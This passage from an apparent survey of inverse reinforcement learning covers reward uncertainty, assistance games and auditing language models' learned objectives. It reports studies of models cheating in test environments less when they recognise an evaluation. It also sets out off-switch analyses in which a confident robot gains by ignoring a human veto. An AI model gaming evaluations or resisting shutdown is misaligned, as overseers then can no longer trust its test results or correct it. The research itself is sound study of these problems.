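| Ice | −3 | −6 | −6 |
| Lava, measured from the ice route | −1 | +6 | −1 |
| Ice, measured from itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lava comes out ahead in the first two rows and ice in the last two, although the routes are the same. On average, lava is 2.5 ahead either way. The zero of a feature is usually an accident of how an engineer encoded it, so a worst-case planner that relies on it can make arbitrary choices.

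The appendix compares three reference points. Setting the starting state's reward to 0 under every candidate reward function makes the robot tend to stay where it is when it is very uncertain about the reward. Setting the reward for the average feature counts from training to 0 makes it fall back on what it would have done in training. The third option subtracts the logarithm of the maximum entropy normalising constant, which adjusts for the total reward available on the map under each candidate. The training counts worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, which meant the robot could usually find a path much like one from training. They expect the best choice to vary with the situation, and a robot in a very different place might have no such path.

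### How much caution gains

A planner can also be more or less cautious. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example on a small grid where only one tile's reward is unknown to the learner. The learner gets one demonstration, which fits either cutting across the tile or going round it. If it plans with the posterior's mean reward, cutting across is worth 8.0 and going round 5.2. If it first subtracts two standard deviations from the mean, cutting across is worth only 2.7, so it goes round.

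They also tested caution on 100 random grids, with five short demonstrations on each. A cautious policy maximised the average return over the worst tenth of the posterior (the conditional value at risk). The table compares it with planning on the mean, using both QVIRL (their fast method) and ValueWalk (the slower sampler described earlier). Returns are scaled so that 0 is a random policy's return and 100 is the best possible return under the true reward. Averages over the posterior can exceed 100 because other reward functions in it may allow higher returns.

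| Method and policy | Return under the true reward | Average over the posterior | Average over its worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, cautious | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, cautious | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |

Planning cautiously improved the worst tenth of results by 2.2 points with ValueWalk and 0.7 with QVIRL, but both gains were smaller than their standard errors. With QVIRL, it also lowered the average result by about 17 points. Bajgar and colleagues think QVIRL approximates the extremes of the posterior less accurately than its mean, which would hurt a planner that depends on the extremes.

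Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides an action's value by its uncertainty:

score = mean value / (1 + λ × uncertainty)

The uncertainty combines disagreement among several value estimates with disagreement among people who rate the rewards, and λ sets how much it counts. Singha tested the program with three simulated raters on a 10 by 10 grid, where three traps gave a misleading reward. A standard deep Q-learning program visited traps about 4,290 times in its last 100 episodes, while Singha's program visited them 274 times. The average reward also fell, from about 166 to 1.2. Singha regards this as intended, because the lost reward came from traps. But reaching the goal earned a reward of 10, so an average of 1.2 suggests that the program often failed to get there.

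This formula has a reference-point problem too. Singha's proofs about the score assume positive values, and dividing a negative value by a larger number raises the score. The short path on the lava map averages −5 with a standard deviation of 2. If λ is 1, its score is −5 / 3, or about −1.7, compared with −6 for the safe path, so the uncertainty makes the short path more attractive.

### Choosing what to ask

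A robot that can ask questions needs a way to choose them. *Active Inverse Reward Design* gives the example of Alice, who is writing a reward for a program that buys flights. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the right flight from a training list, a $7 nonstop one. She also dislikes overnight flights, but the program never picked one in training, so she forgets to penalise them. Her finished reward shows only which flight she likes best. To learn about overnight flights, the program has to ask her to compare two flights she would not have chosen. It offers her two rewards that both ignore stops, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, which is evidence that avoiding an overnight flight matters more to her than saving $2.

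After each answer, the program updates its posterior by inverse reward design. It chooses the next question by expected information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − average over candidate rewards r of H(answer | r)

H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable the answer is. If lava is equally likely to be harmful or harmless and the designer answers reliably, asking whether it is harmful gains 1 bit. Asking the designer to choose between two rewards they like equally gains no information. The answer is just as unpredictable, but it would be a coin toss whatever the true reward was, so the second term cancels the first.

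The researchers tested two types of question. In a discrete query, the designer chooses from a short list of complete rewards. In a feature query, most of the weights are fixed and the designer sets the others, perhaps with a slider, while watching how the behaviour changes. Feature queries take more computation, but people may find them easier to answer than comparisons between rewards that differ in many ways.

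In simulated flight shopping and navigation tasks with 20 features, as few as five small discrete queries, chosen at random, led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. Choosing the queries by information gain improved behaviour further. Large queries did better at first because they quickly identified the best behaviour in training, but small ones eventually reached lower regret. Feature queries worked well even with only one adjustable weight. They could also recover a true reward with hundreds of interactions between features, although the designer set only simple weights.

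These tests used simulated designers whose answers had exactly the error rate that the program assumed. The method also cannot learn the weight of a feature that is missing from the training environment, so the robot could learn about lava only by showing the designer a map that contains some.

### Asking for demonstrations

An inverse reinforcement learning program can choose where a demonstration starts. In simple cases, an obvious rule is to start in the state where the demonstrator's next action is hardest to predict. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can fail. The paper's grid includes a "jail" that nobody can leave. All actions there are equally good, so a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator picks among them at random. A program using an earlier rule of this kind requested a demonstration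 from the jail every time and learned nothing useful. Two rules based on information gain led to an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs.

However, information about the reward isn't always useful for acting. If the safe path on the lava map also took 3 steps, taking it would never be worse, and the robot would have no practical reason to ask about the lava. One of the new rules, PAC-EIG, is therefore designed to gain information about whether the learner's planned action in each state is right, nearly right or clearly wrong. The aim is a "probably approximately correct" policy, which with probability at least 1 − δ loses at most ε compared with the best policy.

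The proof that PAC-EIG reaches this target has three steps:

1. If no policy meets the target yet, there is a state where the learner's action has at least a δ / |S| chance of being clearly wrong, where |S| is the number of states.
2. A demonstrator would behave differently there depending on whether the action is right, so watching one gains at least some minimum amount of information on average.
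3. The learner starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so this cannot go on for ever.

The resulting bound on the expected number of demonstrations is very loose. For a grid with 100 states, 5 actions, a β of 4 and a discount factor of 0.9, it is about 9 trillion when ε and δ are both 0.1. On a random grid of that size with two possible starting points, a version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to frequently visited states met the same target within 50 queries, and did much better than rules that select queries for information about the whole reward. When the learner could start anywhere, all these rules performed about equally, as did an older rule that queries where the current policy risks losing most.

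Requesting a whole demonstration is not always best. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024) found that the learner learned more from one trajectory than from one labelled state, but less than from separate labels on as many well-chosen states as the trajectory contained. Asking for separate states makes sense if a person can label them quickly, but a driver would probably rather drive in a simulator for a minute than label hundreds of unconnected moments.

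### Help as a game for two

In the methods described so far, the machine acts after the person has answered questions or given demonstrations. In an assistance game, the person and the machine both act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the parameters θ that the reward depends on. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximises their expected shared reward. Fern and colleagues introduced the idea in 2014 as the "hidden-goal MDP", and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called it "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning" in 2016.

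In this game, asking a question is an ordinary action, worth taking if the answer is likely to improve later actions enough to outweigh the burden of asking. The person also has a reason to teach. Someone who wants a robot to keep off the grass may walk round it in a wider curve than they would alone, because the extra steps now prevent the robot's mistakes later. A robot that mistook this for ordinary walking would overestimate how much the person dislikes grass. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that what the robot should conclude from an action depends on the person's whole policy, and that the person's best policy depends on what the robot already believes.

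This mutual dependence makes the full game very hard to solve. Researchers usually fix a model of the person, which turns the game into a POMDP, the type of decision problem from the food-truck study. Here, the part of the state that the machine can't see is what the person wants. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) keeps both players as learners and measures how much reward the pair misses over repeated rounds. The person's preferences may differ from round to round, but the whole sequence has to be fixed before play begins. The analysis therefore doesn't cover machines that change what people want, which was the danger in the manipulative advertisement example.

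### Inferring a goal from actions and words together

CLIPS, the system mentioned earlier that uses a language model to weigh an ambiguous instruction together with the person's actions, approximately solves an assistance game. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) assume that the person plans for both players, carries out their own part and sometimes says what comes next. Because speaking takes effort, the person mentions only a few important actions.

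In one household task, a person puts three plates on a table and asks for the forks and knives, and the assistant has to infer how many to bring. In the gem puzzle, a person asks for "the red key" when there are several red keys, and the assistant can choose the one that fits the person's route.

If the assistant has stood still so far and treats its own inaction as part of the person's plan, it may conclude that the person's goal requires no help. CLIPS therefore updates its beliefs using only what the person does and says, and treats its own actions as interventions from outside the plan.

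CLIPS chooses the action with the lowest expected remaining cost:

minimise over actions a: Σ P(plan) × (cost of reaching that plan's goal after a)

This is planning on the average again. Each cost is computed as if the assistant knew the goal, so the calculation ignores the benefit of an action that would reveal it. The rule can find an action that helps with several possible goals, such as fetching a key they all require, but it gives the assistant no reason to ask a question. CLIPS still inferred goals more accurately and helped more efficiently than GPT-4V (an earlier multimodal model), systems that used only the actions, and systems that took instructions literally. Its inferences and choices of how to help also closely matched those of human raters.

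### An assistant for building houses

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied a far larger assistance game. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks, and the assistant helps without seeing the design. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier studies. The person and the assistant both gain 1 point for each block correctly placed or removed, and both lose 1 for each mistake.

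PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to do almost nothing. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, and the shared reward also depended on the person's actions, which made it hard to tell what had helped. Laidlaw and colleagues' method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A tree search, adapted from the chess and Go program AlphaZero, uses these predictions to try out sequences of moves. The search averages the reward over possible designs, as CLIPS averages its costs. But it also simulates the person's next actions and updates its predictions after each one, so it can find that waiting for more evidence is better.

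Training an assistant requires a model that simulates a person. Five people were recorded in 18 building sessions. Working alone for 10 minutes, people finished 80% of a house on average. Models that only maximised reward finished at least 99%. Models cloned from the recordings finished no more than 41%, probably because their errors compounded. A model that combined cloning with planning finished 75% and still predicted individual actions well. Assistants trained with this kind of model generally worked best with simulated people they had not trained with.

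The researchers then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation. The first predicted a builder's next action and acted when its confidence was high, much like code autocomplete. The second had further training on recordings of an expert human assistant. The table shows the results with the simulated person.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
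|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitates builders | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study with real people, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the second imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant, in random order. On a 5-point scale of helpfulness, the imitation assistant averaged 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections. For example, if it built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

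The comparison shows that planning under uncertainty about the goal can work at this scale. It probably overstates the advantage over imitation in general, because the imitation assistant had only nine sessions with the expert to learn from. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't test reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually follows imitation in training chatbots, because it was hard to apply here. They suggest that a similar game could teach language models to ask clarifying questions, with one model playing the user and another judging whether the task was done.

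### When the machine becomes confident

Some researchers hope that uncertainty about the reward will also make machines accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act without human oversight, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person either allow it or switch the robot off. A robot that is uncertain what the person wants expects to do better by leaving the decision to them, provided the person is reasonably rational.

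In a simple version on the lava map, the designer can veto a crossing and send the robot round by the safe path. With the safe path valued at 0, crossing is worth +3 if the lava is harmless and −1 if it is not. At even odds, crossing at once is worth 1 on average. Waiting for the designer's decision is worth 1.5 on average if the designer allows good crossings and vetoes bad ones. The gain of 0.5 is the same as for asking a question.

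The obvious objection is that the gain shrinks as the robot learns. With probability p that the lava is harmless, and a designer who decides wrongly at rate e, the gain over crossing at once is:

gain = (1 − p)(1 − e) − 3pe

| Robot's probability that lava is harmless | Gain if the designer never errs | Gain if the designer errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.10 | −0.04 |
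| 99% | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| 100% | 0 | −0.15 |

If the designer errs 5% of the time, the robot expects to do better by ignoring them once p is above about 86%. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out when the robot defers, whatever its beliefs and whatever the pattern of human error, and finds that the choice depends on only five statistics. It drops the original analysis's assumption of particular distributions, which it considers unrealistic.

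One reply is that a good assistant should behave this way, because if the robot is right 99% of the time when it is 99% confident, waiting for a less reliable person loses reward. But the robot's confidence may be unjustified. In one test in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, the program assumed that the true reward was a simple weighted sum when it wasn't. The answers to its questions made the program very confident, but it still chose badly in new environments.

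The problem is worst when the prior excludes the true reward. If a robot assigns probability 0 to lava being harmful, it can only interpret the designer's veto as a mistake, however often the designer repeats it. A broader prior helps because evidence can raise any nonzero probability. But designers can only add rewards that the robot's features can express, and a long run of misleading evidence could still make the true reward's probability tiny.

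*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argues that people need a shutdown button most when something has gone wrong, so the button shouldn't depend on a faultless prior or reward specification. It proposes a small, verified module that watches for shutdown commands and can override the rest of the system. The system must have no incentive to remove or ignore the module and some small incentive to keep it, even if much of the system's specification is wrong. The paper objects to relying on uncertainty alone, but considers it quite feasible to build such a system within cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

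*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It accepts that assistance games are a real improvement on optimising a fixed target, but points out that the machine is uncertain only about which utility function a person has. It cannot consider that the person may not have one. The previous section's examples of question order and changing tastes make that possibility hard to dismiss. If the person has no utility function, the machine would keep choosing actions to suit one that doesn't exist until people stopped it, which a verified shutdown module would still let them do.

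## Inferring what a language model was trained to pursue

A chatbot's developers can't write down a reward for good answers, so they infer one from what people write or prefer and train the chatbot on it. After training, an auditor may want to infer from the chatbot's answers what it learned to pursue. Both inferences start by treating writing as a series of choices.

### Writing as a Markov decision process

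A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe this as a Markov decision process (MDP) with the reward missing. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. If the text is "The color of the sky" and the model chooses "is", the next state is certain to be "The color of the sky is". The episode ends when the model produces a special end token. The policy is the language model itself, which gives every possible next token a probability. The discount factor sets how strongly shorter answers are preferred. When it is exactly 1, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is worth as much as one of 300.

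The observer therefore knows the transitions perfectly, which is rare in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and can't infer a bad reward by misjudging where an action leads. A method such as GAIL also needs only computing time to try out new text. These advantages last only while the model writes alone, because once a user replies or a web search returns a page, the next state depends on something outside the text.

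The difficulty is the number of possible texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a prompt has about 10⁹⁴ possible continuations of 20 tokens. Maximum entropy fitting can handle the huge number of routes on a road map because the routes share junctions, but once two texts differ, they stay different however they continue.

The log-probability reward described earlier also fits any language model perfectly, so the observer has to restrict the form of the reward. Many studies treat the whole answer as a single action. Shaping then adds a bonus that depends only on the prompt, so it can't affect the choice between two answers to the same prompt.

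### Reward models from human comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a neural network, the reward model, to these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and a β of 1. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximise:

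average R(answer) − k × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The second term penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, and k sets how heavily.

Fitting a reward model is closely related to IRL. Sun and van der Schaar describe both as problems with known transitions and an unknown reward, which is learned from preferences in reward modelling and from behaviour in IRL. One clear advantage of comparisons as evidence is that the person choosing has seen both answers. Someone who writes a demonstration can't have considered 10⁹⁴ alternatives, and an observer who assumes they did may repeat the mistake about the shopper who never noticed the cheaper peanuts. But comparisons cover only what the model happened to write. If both answers contain the same false claim, the choice between them gives no evidence about how much people mind it.

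### Learning from demonstrations

Developers usually train on demonstrations before they collect comparisons. They call this supervised fine-tuning, and it is behavioural cloning with the log loss. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether IRL makes better use of the same texts. Their version of a method called IQLearn adds one term to the cloning loss for each token a in state s:

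loss = −log π(a | s) + λ × [ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γv(s′) ]²

The expression in square brackets has the same form as Cao and colleagues' formula for the reward that explains a policy, given a value v for each state. The extra term therefore penalises large implied rewards and ties each token's probability to the value of the text that follows. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary cloning. The basic version needs only the recorded texts, so the model doesn't have to generate any during training.

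Wulfmeier and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, and a small PaLM2 model, on summarisation, school mathematics and English-to-German translation. IQLearn scored somewhat higher than cloning and produced noticeably more varied answers. Its gains were larger for longer texts and smaller data sets, as expected if cloning's errors compound. On the smallest summarisation data set, cloning got worse as training went on, but IQLearn didn't. GAIL was much harder to use. With T5 it had to start from a cloned model, and with PaLM2 it was very hard to keep stable.

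Letting the model practise added variety but hardly improved its scores. Wulfmeier and colleagues say this is because a model answering a single prompt can't take back a token, so practice can't teach it to undo a mistake. They mention one earlier method that gives the model a backspace.

IQLearn also leaves behind a reward, which could be useful in later training. There was no true reward to compare it with, so the researchers measured its rank correlation with each task's usual score, using the version with some practice:

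| Task | Usual score | IQLearn reward | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Word overlap with a reference (ROUGE-1) | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Translation | Phrase overlap with a reference (BLEU) | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| School mathematics | Correct final number, with a calculator | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The reward captures something about quality, though overlap with a reference is a crude measure of what readers want. The low figure for mathematics may come from the scoring, which counts only the final number. These models are small by current standards, and Wulfmeier and colleagues leave open whether more varied answers help when people later compare them.

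### Working backwards from a trained model

Now suppose RLHF is finished and an auditor has the trained model and the starting model but not the reward. If training reached the best possible policy for the RLHF objective, that policy has a simple form:

trained probability ∝ starting probability × exp(R(answer) / k)

Taking logarithms gives the reward:

R(answer) = k × log(trained probability / starting probability) + a constant for the prompt

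Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and training raises the probability of the polite one from 20% to 60% and lowers that of the rude one from 80% to 40%. If k is 0.1, the polite answer's reward is higher than the rude one's by 0.1 × (log 3 − log 0.5), or about 0.18. An auditor who can't read the probabilities can collect pairs of answers, one from the model before training and one from the trained model, and fit the Bradley-Terry formula as if someone had preferred the trained model's answer every time. With enough pairs and a flexible enough reward, the fitted reward estimates R / k.

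Comparing the two models shows what training changed. If both flatter the user equally often, the estimated weight on flattery is near 0, even if both do so constantly. Real training also stops before the optimum, so the estimate describes what the model learned, which may be less than what the reward encoded.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried this kind of reconstruction on two small open models, the 70-million and 410-million-parameter versions of Pythia. They first trained the models by RLHF to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. The recovered reward is a weighted sum of the base model's activations on a text. They fitted the weights to score harmless text above toxic text, with a heavier penalty for pairs ranked in the wrong order.

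Their simplest demonstration used sentences of the form "The {entity} is {adjective}". Before RLHF, the 70-million-parameter model chose a toxic adjective 151 times in 500, and after RLHF it never did. The reward recovered from these outputs separated toxic from non-toxic sentences fairly well, with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90, but it ranked the sentences only roughly, and its rank correlation with the true reward was 0.40.

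One run of the fitting procedure produced 60 different rewards. Eight of them classified sentences about equally well, although some mainly penalised toxicity and others mainly rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as a strength, because a developer can choose the reward that suits the task. But it also leaves an auditor unable to tell which of these rewards, if any, describes what a particular model pursues.

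In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) compute a posterior over the reward weights rather than a single estimate. They treat each 20-token continuation as one action, start from a bell-shaped prior centred on 0, and use the Bradley-Terry formula as the likelihood. The data arrive in rounds, and each round's posterior becomes the next round's prior. The auditor takes a narrowing posterior as a sign that ambiguity about the reward is shrinking, while a widening one may mean that the rounds conflict or that the assumed form of the reward is wrong.

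A narrow posterior alone is weak evidence that the inferred reward is right, because an observer with the wrong behavioural model can also become more certain, as in the example of the walker who had never noticed the dirt path. Bou and colleagues' approximation treats the weights as independent, which tends to understate uncertainty when features overlap. They therefore add a check that separates uncertainty about a text due to noise in the preferences from uncertainty due to disagreement among the rewards that remain plausible. The check uses the same subtraction as the formula for choosing informative questions. The auditor then inserts irrelevant keywords into prompts. Uncertainty should rise on these odd inputs if the reward is sound, whereas it falls if the reward relies on the keywords as a shortcut.

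### Trade-offs in polite speech

Weights on a network's internal numbers are hard to interpret. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, instead fit a reward with three named parts, taken from a psychological model of polite speech. In a typical test, someone has baked a cake, the speaker privately gives it between one and five stars, and the language model chooses what the speaker would say from eight options, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". Each option has a total utility:

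utility = ω₁ × informative + ω₂ × kind + ω₃ × self-presentation

The informative part is higher if a listener would infer the true number of stars, and the kind part if the listener would infer a good rating. The self-presentation part is higher if the listener would infer that the speaker has a particular balance of honesty and kindness, given by a further parameter, φ. At φ = 1 the speaker wants to appear purely informative, and at φ = 0 purely kind. The Boltzmann formula converts utilities into choice probabilities, and Bayesian inference estimates the weights from how often the model picks each option.

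In the original study with people, speakers who wanted to be both honest and kind often described a one-star cake indirectly, as "not amazing". φ was 0.49 for people told only to be informative and 0.37 for those told to be kind.

Murthy and colleagues fitted the model to systems from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at three levels of reasoning effort. The reasoning versions put more weight on information than on kindness. Instructions to be informative or kind moved the weights in the expected direction, but further than they moved people's weights. They also followed eight training runs that combined two open base models, two sets of human or synthetic feedback and two training methods. Most of the change in the weights came in the first quarter of training, and the choice of base model seemed to matter more than the feedback or the method.

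The weights are easy to interpret because the researchers chose the three parts in advance, but the method would still assign those three weights to a model that picked its words for a fourth reason. A sentence of instructions in the prompt was also enough to change the model's objective, which is a reason not to describe a model's objective as one fixed thing.

### Testing a recovered objective

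An inferred objective should predict what the model does on prompts that were not used to fit it. Murthy and colleagues' weights had an average squared error of 0.03 on held-out data, compared with 0.06 for weights drawn at random. This is a real improvement, but random weights are a low standard, and a stronger test would compare the polite-speech model with a different explanation of the same choices. Even perfect prediction would not establish the model's objective, because a clone that only imitates the model's behaviour also predicts well. Two objectives can also agree on every tested prompt and differ elsewhere. For example, "avoid rude words" and "avoid hurting people" agree on most insults, so testing on insults might not distinguish them.

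Altered prompts can distinguish such objectives. Joselowitz and colleagues paraphrased a harmless notice about deleting a Wikipedia page. The toxicity classifier's score hardly changed (5.21 to 5.28), but the reward recovered with the larger model fell from 18.28 to 7.75. When they removed the insult from a rude sentence, the classifier's score rose from 1.28 to 4.13, while the reward recovered with the smaller model rose only from 1.37 to 1.39. Both recovered rewards usually had the right sign, but they clearly depended on something besides toxicity.

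An auditor who knows the training reward, as in a laboratory experiment, can compare the recovered reward with it directly, or check whether the recovered reward reproduces the expected labels. In their main experiment, Joselowitz and colleagues report that the recovered rewards sorted toxic from harmless comments with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. In their error analysis, however, the smaller model's recovered reward caught only 50% of the toxic comments and passed 99.2% of the harmless ones, which is about 75% accuracy on an evenly divided test set. The pairs used for fitting also appear to be labelled comments standing in for the outputs of a perfectly trained model. A reward fitted to such pairs can learn to recognise toxicity regardless of what the trained model learned.

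This comparison also assumes that the model came to pursue its training reward. It may have learned to pursue something else that earned the same reward in training, such as avoiding certain topics. A method that correctly detected this would score badly, while one that returned the training reward would score well despite missing what the model had learned. Agreement with a known reward is therefore a poor check on what a particular model pursues, though it is a good check on a method's mathematics.

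Retraining asks whether the recovered reward works as a reward. The auditor goes back to the starting model, trains it on the recovered reward and compares the result with the original trained model. The table gives Joselowitz and colleagues' average toxicity probabilities on a standard set of prompts, over 15 runs:

| Model | Before RLHF | RLHF with the classifier | RLHF with the recovered reward |
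|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.38% | 6.71% | 6.15% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.65% | 22.16% | 22.29% |

For the smaller model, this is a meaningful success. The test can also fail, as it did when a reward recovered after a poor round of RLHF raised the same model's toxicity to 16.51%. The match for the larger model is weak evidence, because the original training had lowered toxicity by only about 1.5 points and results varied by more than 1 point between runs. Bou and colleagues also retrained a model, using the mean of their posterior as the reward, and report toxicity reductions comparable to those from the original reward.

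Several rewards can produce the same trained model, so successful retraining doesn't identify which one was used. The penalty for moving away from the starting model makes the rewards harder to tell apart, because it keeps all the retrained models close together. Differences between rewards may appear only under heavier optimisation or on other kinds of prompt.

### A model that recognises a test

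All three tests assume that the model follows the same policy during an audit as in ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small experiment with two of Anthropic's models in an environment that tempts them to cheat. Adding a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% of attempts to 7%, and that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

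An observer who applied the Boltzmann formula to the new model, with β at 1, would infer that cheating is worth less than honest work, by 0.66 without the extra line and by 2.59 with it. Suppose the model cheats 7% of the time when it recognises a test and 34% of the time when it doesn't, the same rates as with and without the line, and that it recognises nine tests in ten. The auditor would then measure a cheating rate of 9.7%, while users would experience 34%. More tests of the same kind would make the auditor's estimate more precise but no closer to 34%. As with the lava that appears only on another map, the recordings contain too few of the situations that matter.

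The change in behaviour has at least two possible explanations. The model may be hiding a willingness to cheat, or the added line may have made it clearer that the user didn't want cheating. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) provides some evidence for the importance of the second. It compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the evaluations, whereas one would expect models that were hiding bad behaviour from testers to do better. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured improved its results substantially if the description was right and worsened them if it was wrong. The experiment doesn't rule out concealment, because a model trying to deceive its testers could also use the correct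 description. But it suggests that an auditor should record how a model interprets the task, much as the food-truck study inferred beliefs along with desires.

Measuring a model's awareness of being evaluated doesn't by itself show how that awareness affects its behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic looked inside the model for signs that it was treating the situation as a test. A judge model connected those signs to a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the published results give little or no indication of how the choices changed, or by how much. An auditor would need to know both to correct an inferred reward.

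One remedy is to make the test resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, from OpenAI, takes real conversations with identifying details removed and has the new model continue them. Because people actually write such prompts, the auditor's sample is more representative and the test is harder for the model to recognise. The method is harder to apply to agents. If the new model runs a command that the old one didn't, the tester has to simulate the result, and an unconvincing result is another clue that the model is being tested.

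Auditors can also read the model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test, but this evidence may be getting less reliable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor these systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.
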